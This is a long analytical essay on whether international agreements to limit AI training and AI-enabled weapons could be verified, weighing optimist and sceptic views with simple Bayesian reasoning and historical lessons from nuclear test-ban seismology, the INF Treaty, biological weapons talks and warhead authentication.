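Daley argues that improving the technology might even make agreement less likely. If the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, each would want data on the other's chips, network traffic and power use to check the declarations. But the same data might show how quickly a rival could mobilise its computers for a war effort, or how often its leading laboratory runs experiments. Better AI tools would help the verifier find violations, but they would also help it work out these secrets, including from old data it had stored.

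Each government might therefore release less data, which would make the other less certain of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty would use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would need more data and so renew the original fear of spying.

This cycle could stop an agreement, but Daley does not show that it must. Governments have broken similar cycles by bargaining over access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but Vaynman and Volpe note that it ended them after a set period, partly to limit what each side could learn. Daley proposes designing checks that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state see what the verifier collected and kept. Daley writes that whether this can work against a powerful state "remains conjecture".

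### How well nuclear precedents fit

A government might have more to lose by opening its AI data centres to inspectors than by opening its nuclear plants, since the same data centres could serve banks, laboratories and intelligence agencies. Supporters of AI verification often point to nuclear inspections, and civilian nuclear technology is also hard to tell from military, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually separate from other industry. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe found that the officials raised no wider security worries and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

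The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable where more than 60 specialists discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They noted that private companies lead AI development, and that governments have less direct influence over it than over nuclear weapons, which they built and controlled themselves. They also thought the risks of AI were much less well understood than the effects of nuclear weapons. This matters for verification because states can't agree on how to detect significant violations until they agree on which violations are significant. The participants doubted that an organisation modelled on the IAEA would suit AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further, calling it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy because AI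 is a general-purpose technology.

In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) also question how much nuclear history can teach people about AI. They criticised the comparison in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* too. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international system, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. But the two tasks may overlap, because Daley's proposed agreement would depend on national laws that require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A government that passed such laws for its own reasons would already have done some of the work needed to verify the agreement.

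*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) adds that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects a country to check that its civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Arms control treaties let states check compliance with limits they have accepted on their own weapons and tests. A cap on AI training agreed between Washington and Beijing would be closer to arms control, so the IAEA's experience with civilian reactors is only partly relevant.

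These criticisms weaken one argument for optimism, but they do not show that verification is impossible. Panda and McKeon think nuclear history still offers useful guidance on verification, and they urge researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. In their view, limited technology held back nuclear verification, but the main obstacles were political. They also warn against worst-case thinking, which governments are prone to when the stakes are high. A government may reject checks that would catch any likely form of cheating because it can imagine a cleverer one that would evade them.

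### AI-enabled weapons

The sceptics' case is strongest when a treaty restricts how a weapon behaves. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones from choosing their own targets. A verifier would need to know how a drone's software will act in war, including when the drone loses contact with its operator. Tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. Reading the code may not be enough, because much of the behaviour can come from a trained model whose inner workings nobody can interpret reliably. Even a perfect inspection would apply only to the software installed that day, and the owner could replace it overnight on thousands of drones.

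Data centres stay in one place, where a verifier can install seals and cameras, but a drone would have to carry its monitoring equipment into battle. If the equipment kept reporting which software was running, its signals might reveal the drone's position. The owner would therefore want to switch it off during battle, when limits on that software matter most.

Verification would also reveal valuable secrets. An enemy who learned how a drone recognises tanks could work out how to disguise its own. Vaynman and Volpe point out that even visits to civilian drone factories could help an adversary plan to bomb or sabotage plants that might make military drones during a war. They also show that drones have become much harder to control. Until about 2006, military drones were easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and states reached an agreement that they could monitor with their own intelligence.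 Since then, cheap civilian drones have spread and come to resemble military ones, and states have considered limits without agreeing on any.

Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification at data centres, expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious effort. They attribute this to technical limits and political sensitivity, and expect the political problem to remain even with the most suitable methods. For detailed rules on a weapon's behaviour, it is probably true for now that no method can work without unacceptable drawbacks. It is plausible, but not established, that no technical method can ever work.

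States could choose rules that are easier to check. They might limit the number, range or explosive payload of drones, whether or not AI controls them, since inspectors can count or measure these. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of what they possess, because other states can observe the effects. But those states can then respond only after the damage is done, and the wreckage of a drone might not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

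Some rules might survive without verification. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that AI must not weaken the safeguards on nuclear command. A rival could hardly check compliance with such a rule without inspecting one of a government's most secret systems. But a government that fears an accidental nuclear war has reason to keep AI out of launch decisions whatever its rival does.

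### Whether methods could be ready in time

Past verification work often took more time than may be available for AI. Daley notes that the Group of Scientific Experts took two decades to develop methods for verifying a nuclear test ban. Harack and colleagues think developing verification for data centres would take only a few years once intense work begins.

A rule may also become outdated while engineers are building the checks for it. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from a permitted training run. Reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, can gain abilities without a new training run to declare. Daley therefore treats the size of training runs as a useful warning sign for the near future, and expects the parties would have to keep changing what they monitor.

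Whether checks would come too late depends largely on when people start work on them, and that work doesn't require a treaty. Daley suggests that government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists begin with national or unofficial trials. These would measure what each verification system detects, which secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

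## Why a short period of thinking settles little either way

Many of the optimists' methods exist only as designs, while many of the sceptics' arguments rule out only some methods. A person who has thought about verification for an afternoon or a week usually knows less than either group. On the third view, that person should barely change their mind in either direction. In so short a time, they would probably miss a working method even if one existed, and would probably also miss the flaw in a broken one.

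### One working method, or none at all

One working example is enough to show that an adequate verification method exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of. Finding a fatal flaw in each of ten proposals shows only that those ten fail.

Optimists face the same difficulty when they try to show that their example works. Anyone who calls a method adequate is claiming that no trick for evading it would succeed, including tricks nobody has thought of, and a critic can refute that claim with a single one that would. A few minutes' thought can therefore sometimes show that a particular proposal fails, but it can hardly ever show that a proposal would survive a determined cheat, or that every other proposal would fail too.

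Both claims are also incomplete without a specific rule and date, since a method might exist for one kind of rule but not another, or in 2030 but not in 2026.

### What a failed search is worth

The more likely a search was to find a method if one existed, the more its failure suggests that none exists. If you glance round a room for a lost earring and don't see it, you have learned very little about whether it is there. You learn much more if you still haven't found it after lifting the carpet and emptying the drawers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, quantifies this.

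Suppose 500 of 1,000 problems that look equally hard have a solution, so the probability that any one of them has a solution is 50 per cent. Suppose also that an afternoon's thought has a 5 per cent chance of finding a solution where there is one. Spending an afternoon on each problem would then produce 25 solutions and 975 failures. Of those failures, 500 would be on problems that have no solution and 475, or about 49 per cent, on problems that have one. Failing to find a solution in an afternoon therefore lowers the probability that there is one only from 50 per cent to about 49.

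If serious research has an 80 per cent chance of finding a solution where there is one, it finds 400 and misses 100. Only 100 of its 600 failures involve a problem that has a solution, so a failed search lowers the probability that a solution exists to about 17 per cent. In general, if p is the probability before the search that a method exists, and d is the chance that the search would find an existing method, the probability after a failed search is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

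A sceptic who sees a 10 per cent chance of finding adequate verification methods, and spends a fruitless afternoon on the problem, ends at 9.5 per cent. An optimist who starts at 90 per cent ends at 89.5 per cent. They disagree almost as much as before, and their confidence must come from elsewhere, perhaps from their general views about technology or rival governments.

The 5 and 80 per cent are illustrations, since nobody has measured either. One reason to think the true figure for an afternoon is low is that the useful ideas are scattered across many specialisms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that researchers have worked for decades on hardware and cryptography that let someone make credible claims about data without revealing it. Someone who doesn't know these techniques may assume that an inspector must either see the data or take the owner's word. Cankaya's *All hands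 on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* lists the people the field needs, including cryptographers, silicon photonics experts, veterans of treaty verification and specialists in the hardware of high-frequency trading. Few people know much about more than two of these fields.

### The same test for a promising scheme

Suppose instead that someone thinks of a scheme, studies it for a week and finds nothing wrong with it. Assume that half of such schemes are sound, and that every sound scheme would pass a week's study, but so would nine in ten flawed ones. Of 1,000 schemes, 500 sound ones and 450 flawed ones would pass. A scheme that passes therefore has a 500 in 950 chance of being sound, or about 53 per cent, which is three percentage points higher than before the week's study.

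The table starts from even odds in each case and shows how the answer changes as the work gets more thorough.

| Chance that the work finds a method (or a flaw) if there is one | Probability that a method exists, after the work finds none | Probability that a scheme is sound, after the work finds no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 51% |
| 10% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 17% | 83% |
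| 95% | 5% | 95% |

It may be reasonable to assume that 90 per cent of flawed schemes would get through a week of study, even though most software developers find bugs faster than that, because verifying a treaty is harder than testing ordinary software. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes two tasks that are both called verification. In ordinary computer science, a developer examines a system they control. Under a treaty, somebody else controls the system and sends signals meant to show that it complies. The second task has all the difficulties of the first, plus the problem of trust. Ordinary bugs are accidents, and tests find many of them by chance, but a cheating state would look for exactly the fault that the tests miss.

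Designers are also poorly placed to find that fault, because they test a scheme against the attacks they have imagined. Some attacks do not appear on a design diagram. *If you can't trust then verify* (2026), a blog post about hardware for AI treaties, gives the example of Rowhammer, in which a program reads rows of computer memory in a certain rhythm and so changes the data in neighbouring rows. The program has no bug in the usual sense, and the memory's logical design may be correct, because the fault comes from the physics of the cells. The post also describes how researchers hid malicious functions in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This left the circuit layout unchanged, so an ordinary optical inspection would not detect it.

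A scheme that must withstand a state therefore needs a prototype and a red team. A prototype includes physical details that a paper design leaves out, and it lets engineers measure how often the equipment misses a violation or wrongly flags an honest operator. A red team adds people who have an incentive to find flaws. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, describes one such trial now under way. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded red team is attacking it. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This matters because a company that chose its own tests might choose ones it expected to pass.

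Even then, the result depends on how capable the red team is compared with a real opponent. A small team working for a few months might find only half the flaws that an intelligence agency could exploit. A scheme that survived such a test would have only a 67 per cent chance of being sound.

### A one-week verdict and its revision

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, spent "around a week" studying whether governments could fit data centres at short notice with checks that would let chips run finished models but substantially slow the training of new ones. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer concluded that this was "still an open question", partly because nobody seemed to have built a demonstration that met the required standard.

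Clymer later added a note to the post. After thinking more and talking to more people, Clymer now thought it was feasible to develop the measures on short notice and expected that someone would probably prototype some of them within a few months.

Clymer's first verdict was sensible after a week of thinking, because it left the matter open. A reader who took it as evidence against verification would have had to reconsider when Clymer revised it. The revised verdict is still one person's judgement about what engineers could build, and a working prototype would be much better evidence. A single case also can't show that further thought usually makes people more hopeful, since someone who finds verification promising after a week and later loses faith in it may never publish a correction.

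### Grace's complaint and its bearing on verification

Katja Grace used similar reasoning earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), to discuss whether to slow AI at all. Grace observed that people who feared extinction from AI had spent about 15 years trying to make it safe by technical means, while mostly dismissing the idea of slowing it down. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but thought that "a decent amount of thinking should happen before writing off everything" of that kind.

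Grace's main complaint was that researchers met enormous difficulties in technical safety with enormous efforts, yet took the first difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to stop. Grace called this a "can't do attitude" and said that if people had treated technical safety the same way, the field would have closed in 2005. More tentatively, Grace suspected that people treated partial success as no success, and so saw a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. Someone who thought this way would also reject a verification scheme because a state could evade it at great expense, even though that expense might deter the state.

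The essay also gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but by Grace's account nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The lack of a drug during those eleven years was poor evidence that penicillin could not become one, because hardly anyone was trying to develop it.

Grace was not writing specifically about verification, and many of the essay's ways of slowing AI need no treaty. For example, researchers might decline work they consider dangerous, or laboratories might agree on precautions among themselves. The two problems Grace compares also differ in that a verifier always faces an opponent who studies its methods and adapts to them, while some technical safety problems have no human adversary. Equal effort on both could therefore have unequal chances of success. This weakens the comparison, but it does not justify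 dismissing verification after an afternoon's thought.

Four years later, Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which cites Grace, made a similar argument but paid more attention to the obstacles. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody should dismiss the possibility of extraordinary international effort, because political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Carlsmith also thinks that restraint faces significant barriers even with that will, and that some versions could do more harm than good, for example by concentrating power. On this view, more thought could make someone either more or less favourable to restraint.

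AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) applies this point directly to verification. It describes sceptics who reason that states would accept only checks that protect their secrets, that the technology for such checks is not yet robust, and that an agreement may therefore have to wait for years of research. The article replies that these sceptics have overlooked another class of method. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff, examine hardware and read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI agents would help them search this material.

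If the sceptics did overlook such inspections, their argument fails as a case against all methods, even if the proposal itself is weak. But the article also calls verification "completely feasible with low-tech methods", a claim that needs testing as much as any hardware scheme does. The article cites no trial in which a company tried to deceive inspectors who had this kind of access. It also assumes that states would accept losing secrets, on the ground that rivals can steal most of them anyway.

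Some people who favour strict limits describe their own work more cautiously. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published a plan for slowing AI development in July 2026. In a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, one of its researchers writes that many on the team had different intuitions about secret AI projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The post describes further progress on analysing such projects as very tractable, and the team is considering prizes for useful research. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt, describes its proposed treaty measures as first drafts. On that site, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says readers should not treat the measures as "confident or authoritative" and that the subject will probably need a great deal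 of work by experts.

### How much searching people have done

The search for verification methods has so far been short and small, so a continued lack of them is less worrying than it would be if governments had already searched hard. Amodo traces the field to 2020, a month before the release of the language model GPT-3. That year, Miles Brundage and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks called for experts to apply established methods from computer security, hardware and cryptography to make AI development verifiable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) then looked at the record of nuclear treaties.

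Most of the detailed work dates from 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Trager was still urging an audience of AI safety researchers to work on the subject. In June the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that some facts could be verified already or soon would be, including the location and amount of compute and how its owner divides it between training and inference. Harack and colleagues published their long study in July. By the summer of 2026 there were enough proposals for Koopmanschap and Barten to write their comparison.

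Researchers have also begun to design whole systems instead of separate parts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out how equipment in a data centre would record evidence and how the two sides would later evaluate it in a sealed environment. Its designers call this method "tentative plan A", with cryptographic proofs as a "tentative plan B" if those mature. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with recomputation. The firm says it believes verification is possible, but it stands to gain from government support for the work, and the pilot's results will be better evidence.

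Workshop attendance gives a rough idea of how many people work on verification. Cankaya reports that about 40 people came to a meeting in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, and calls it the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. They largely agreed on what a minimal working system should look like. According to FAR.AI's page on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day workshop in May 2026, which the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a leading computer security conference. That workshop covered the wider subject of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, so not everyone present was working on treaties.

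Grants have been small as well. Cankaya writes that a lack of talent and funding holds the field back, and that one person with the right skills can make a noticeable difference. That would be unlikely if researchers had already tried the obvious ideas.

The search has also taken place mostly outside China. Participants at the Berkeley meeting found that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and almost nobody working on treaty verification. A method has to satisfy Chinese officials as well as American ones, and Chinese engineers might notice flaws and solutions that American and European teams have missed.

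### Proofs, long failures and deadlines

Brief thinking is sometimes enough to settle a question. For example, a short proof shows that two even numbers never add up to an odd number, so nobody has to check every pair. A short argument can likewise rule out every verification method if it identifies something that they would all need and cannot have. The argument about copying comes close, since no inspector, whatever their tools, can be sure of having found every copy of a finished model.

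An argument of this kind applies only where its premises hold. The one about copying rules out verifying a ban on possessing an existing model, but not a rule about training new ones. Many other arguments for impossibility concern only the methods people have tried. The poor record of chip security and the immaturity of current privacy technology, for example, don't rule out other methods.

A long, unsuccessful search by experts is stronger evidence that no adequate method exists than a single unsuccessful week. Suppose twenty people each spend an afternoon looking for a method, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding one if it exists. The chance that all twenty miss an existing method is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so their joint failure lowers a 50 per cent probability that one exists to about 26 per cent. But if all twenty have read the same papers and try the same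 ideas, their attempts are not independent. Their joint failure is then little more evidence than one person's, and the probability stays close to 49 per cent.

According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of arms control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden functions. This is good evidence that an AI treaty should not depend on both sides trusting the same chip.

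It is weaker evidence against verification as a whole, because a design might do without such a chip. The post describes a draft design by Cankaya in which a piece of glass with no electronics splits the light in a data centre's cables into identical copies. Each side then processes its own copy on computers it built itself. Cankaya asked the post's author to stress that many parts of the design still need extensive work. Early failures can also be a poor guide to later systems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, though their weaker predecessors had missed some major violations.

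Governments may have to decide before anyone has searched properly for verification methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI, analyses which events and changes in AI could leave governments less able to restrain it later, even if they wanted to. In the commentary on *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, the drafters warn that verification will become harder and more expensive as AI capabilities advance, and "might even become impossible". If they are right and governments wait for a firm answer, a method that would work today might no longer work by the time researchers have finished testing it.

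The consequences of this uncertainty depend on the decision being made. A government deciding whether to pay for research needs to know how likely the research is to find a method that works. If there is a 50 per cent chance that such a method exists, and an 80 per cent chance that research would find it if it does, the chance of success is 40 per cent. Even a sceptic who sees only a 10 per cent chance that a method exists should put the chance of success at 8 per cent, which may justify the expense if the alternative is a dangerous race. But before a government stakes its security on a particular scheme, it needs to know whether that scheme works, and a week of study that turned up no flaw is nowhere near enough to establish that.

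Grace suggests that people who must act without having thought for long should fall back on actions that look good under many different assumptions. People disagree about which actions those are. Grace includes slowing down a dangerous technology, whereas Dodge and Hochberg would presumably choose to stay ahead of China. A government could pay for prototypes and red teams under either policy.

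## What sustained work achieved in earlier arms control

Governments and scientists worked for years on a few verification problems in earlier arms control. The best documented is how to detect underground nuclear tests. Seismologists took about ten years from the first expert conference to reach the accuracy that American negotiators wanted, which was too late for the treaty then under discussion.

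### The Geneva experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had created public pressure for a ban. The United States wanted a working control system in place before a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study detection before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he agreed. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July 1958.

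They soon agreed that tests in the air or the sea would be easy to detect, because these give off sound waves and often radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may give off nothing but seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The experts had recordings of just one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

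There was one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground should first drop. But background noise often hides the first movement of a small event.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining that followed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The experts' report, quoted in *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear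 Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton tests, so inspectors would have to visit those sites.

### Disagreement over the same data

The agreement lasted only a few months. In January 1959 American diplomats announced that new tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, so the planned network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Physicists at RAND then showed that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a technique called decoupling, might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A panel of American advisers thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* acknowledges that its estimates rested on a small sample of tests.

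Soviet and Western scientists met again in November 1959 to examine the new data. They ended up far apart, as Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Americans fitted the line M = 3.65 + log Y to the explosions, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out some readings, recalculated others and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. On the American line, a one-kiloton test had to be distinguished from 25,000 earthquakes a year of similar or greater size, compared with 3,000 on the Soviet line. Each scientist took his own country's side on the disputed points, although Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith.

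Later evidence was more favorable to the optimists. Richards and Zavales compare what Carl Romney, a US government seismologist, told Congress or assumed around 1959 with what seismologists later found.

| Question | Estimate around 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, even with a sparser network |
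| Yield of an underground test of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | About 10 in Nevada, 2.5 in Kazakhstan |
| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China that could pass for a five-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | About zero |

All four errors made a ban look harder to verify than it was. But the 1958 experts were also wrong, because their method, which relied on the direction of the first movement, proved very unreliable, and verification eventually worked by a different one.

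### Three inspections or seven

While the science was unsettled, diplomats argued about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit on Soviet territory each year. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 visits and the Soviet Union offered three. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in spies.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree. That December Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter had been present.

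Ten private meetings in January 1963 failed to settle how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban would allow each year. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged useful data, including a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations, before Moscow ended the talks. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

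The difference between three and seven inspections was large enough to matter. By then, American data suggested that 10 to 15 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would have a magnitude of 4.75 or more and remain unidentified. If three of twelve unidentified events in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited the site, three inspections would have a 62 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 95 per cent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 25 and 58 per cent.

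Seismologists could supply figures like these, but governments had to decide how much risk to accept. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about tolerable uncertainty. Even a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the ban. Richards and Zavales doubt the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty at any number Moscow would accept, and in July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections, including the two or three he had offered before.

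That August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, and it contained no verification provisions because each side could monitor the other from outside. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Project Vela

The dispute led to more money for research. Before 1960, seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The 1959 panel recommended about $18 million a year (roughly $200 million in today's prices), and the government spent it. Much of the work took place under Project Vela, a programme of the Defense Department's research agency.

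Vela paid for a worldwide network of seismographs that recorded in a standard format, which made readings from different countries easier to compare. *Seismograph Diplomacy* (2020) counts 75 stations by 1964 and 120 at the peak, none in the Eastern Bloc. Better records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Placing instruments in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio five to ten times.

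The decisive advance in distinguishing explosions from earthquakes came from studying surface waves. Until 1963 the negotiators had considered little except the faster waves that travel through the Earth's interior. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. A 1965 US test in the Aleutian Islands produced surface waves with a magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have been expected to reach 6.1. Because magnitude scales are logarithmic, this means the explosion's surface waves were more than 100 times smaller.

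A study that Richards and Zavales cite found that seismologists could recognise 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests. Comparing the two kinds of wave identified the rest. By the late 1960s, then, scientists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, although the network still needed more stations around Eurasia.

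By 1958, seismologists who worked on quarry blasts had known for years that explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves, but this part of the answer had not reached the people who needed it. Quarry blasts were usually too small to detect far away, and nobody had a collection of underground nuclear tests to compare them with. The underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed supplied that collection.

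### The Joint Verification Experiment and the 1996 network

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?*, published by Arms Control Wonk, that arguments about Soviet cheating were still delaying the treaty in the Senate under President Reagan.

Geology caused some of the suspicion. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. By the formulas in Richards and Zavales, a 150-kiloton test there, the largest allowed, would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would conclude that the yield was about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

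In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists bring instruments to their test sites and measure a nuclear explosion directly. Each side could then check its seismic estimates against a known explosion on the other's territory. The experiment also showed that visiting scientists could work at a secret site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

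In 1996, negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its monitoring network is designed to have 337 facilities, including 170 seismic stations and others that detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. The 50 main seismic stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. The target American officials named in the early 1960s corresponded to about magnitude 4.

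The treaty has still not come into force. All 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts the number of ratifications at 179. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand the on-site inspections that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. The treaty's organisation can only practise them, as about 250 experts did in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

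Very small tests are still hard to detect. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States, which suspects China of conducting decoupled tests, set off ordinary explosives underground to learn how to recognise them. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, treat the allegation as unconfirmed. After 68 years of work, the method detects tests above a certain size, but whether a smaller test took place can still be disputed.

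### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

For decades Soviet leaders treated foreign inspectors as spies. Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned that position in the 1980s, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, watched crews destroy them and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how Americans at the Soviet factory X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

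In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, the policy researcher Tim Fist says that this X-ray machine made the treaty possible. It measured a missile's diameter and little else, without showing the parts of the design that Moscow wanted to keep secret. But the machine began work only in 1990, more than two years after the signing, and X-rays were not new, so the treaty depended more on Soviet permission than on a technical breakthrough.

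Factory inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected by means other than inspections.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no means of verification, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1991 the member states set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to look for verification methods. Over four sessions in 1992 and 1993, the group assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, monitoring of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. It concluded that some of them could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that states were complying.

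That fell far short of a system that could detect cheating. Cheating is hard to detect because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. From 1995 member states nevertheless negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations, regular visits and investigations of suspicious sites. They met 24 times and produced a 210-page draft. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected both the draft and the whole approach behind it in July 2001. It said the protocol would not improve compliance and would put American security and commercial secrets at risk.

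VEREX only reviewed techniques that already existed, and governments gave it nothing like Vela's budget or its years of experiments. The ten years from 1991 to 2001 therefore show that states could not agree on a modest system, but they are weaker evidence about whether a good one was possible.

### Checking that a warhead is real

Scientists have worked much longer on warhead authentication. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, the state might hand over a convincing dummy and keep the real weapon. An inspector could expose the dummy by measuring its radiation in detail, but the same measurements of a real warhead would reveal how to build one. The American government ran a trial with mock inspectors in 1967 and found that the inspectors learned classified information.

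One answer is an "information barrier", a computer that takes the detailed measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002. The inspector must trust that the computer isn't rigged to show green, and the owner must trust that it isn't secretly storing the measurements.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Their method compares a warhead with one that the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile:

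1. The owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a certain detector, the owner sets that detector to 700.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare a special set for a fake.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and each detector adds the neutrons it receives to its starting count.
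4. If the warhead matches, every detector ends at about 1,000. The inspector sees a uniform result that gives away nothing about the design. A fake would leave a pattern of higher and lower numbers.

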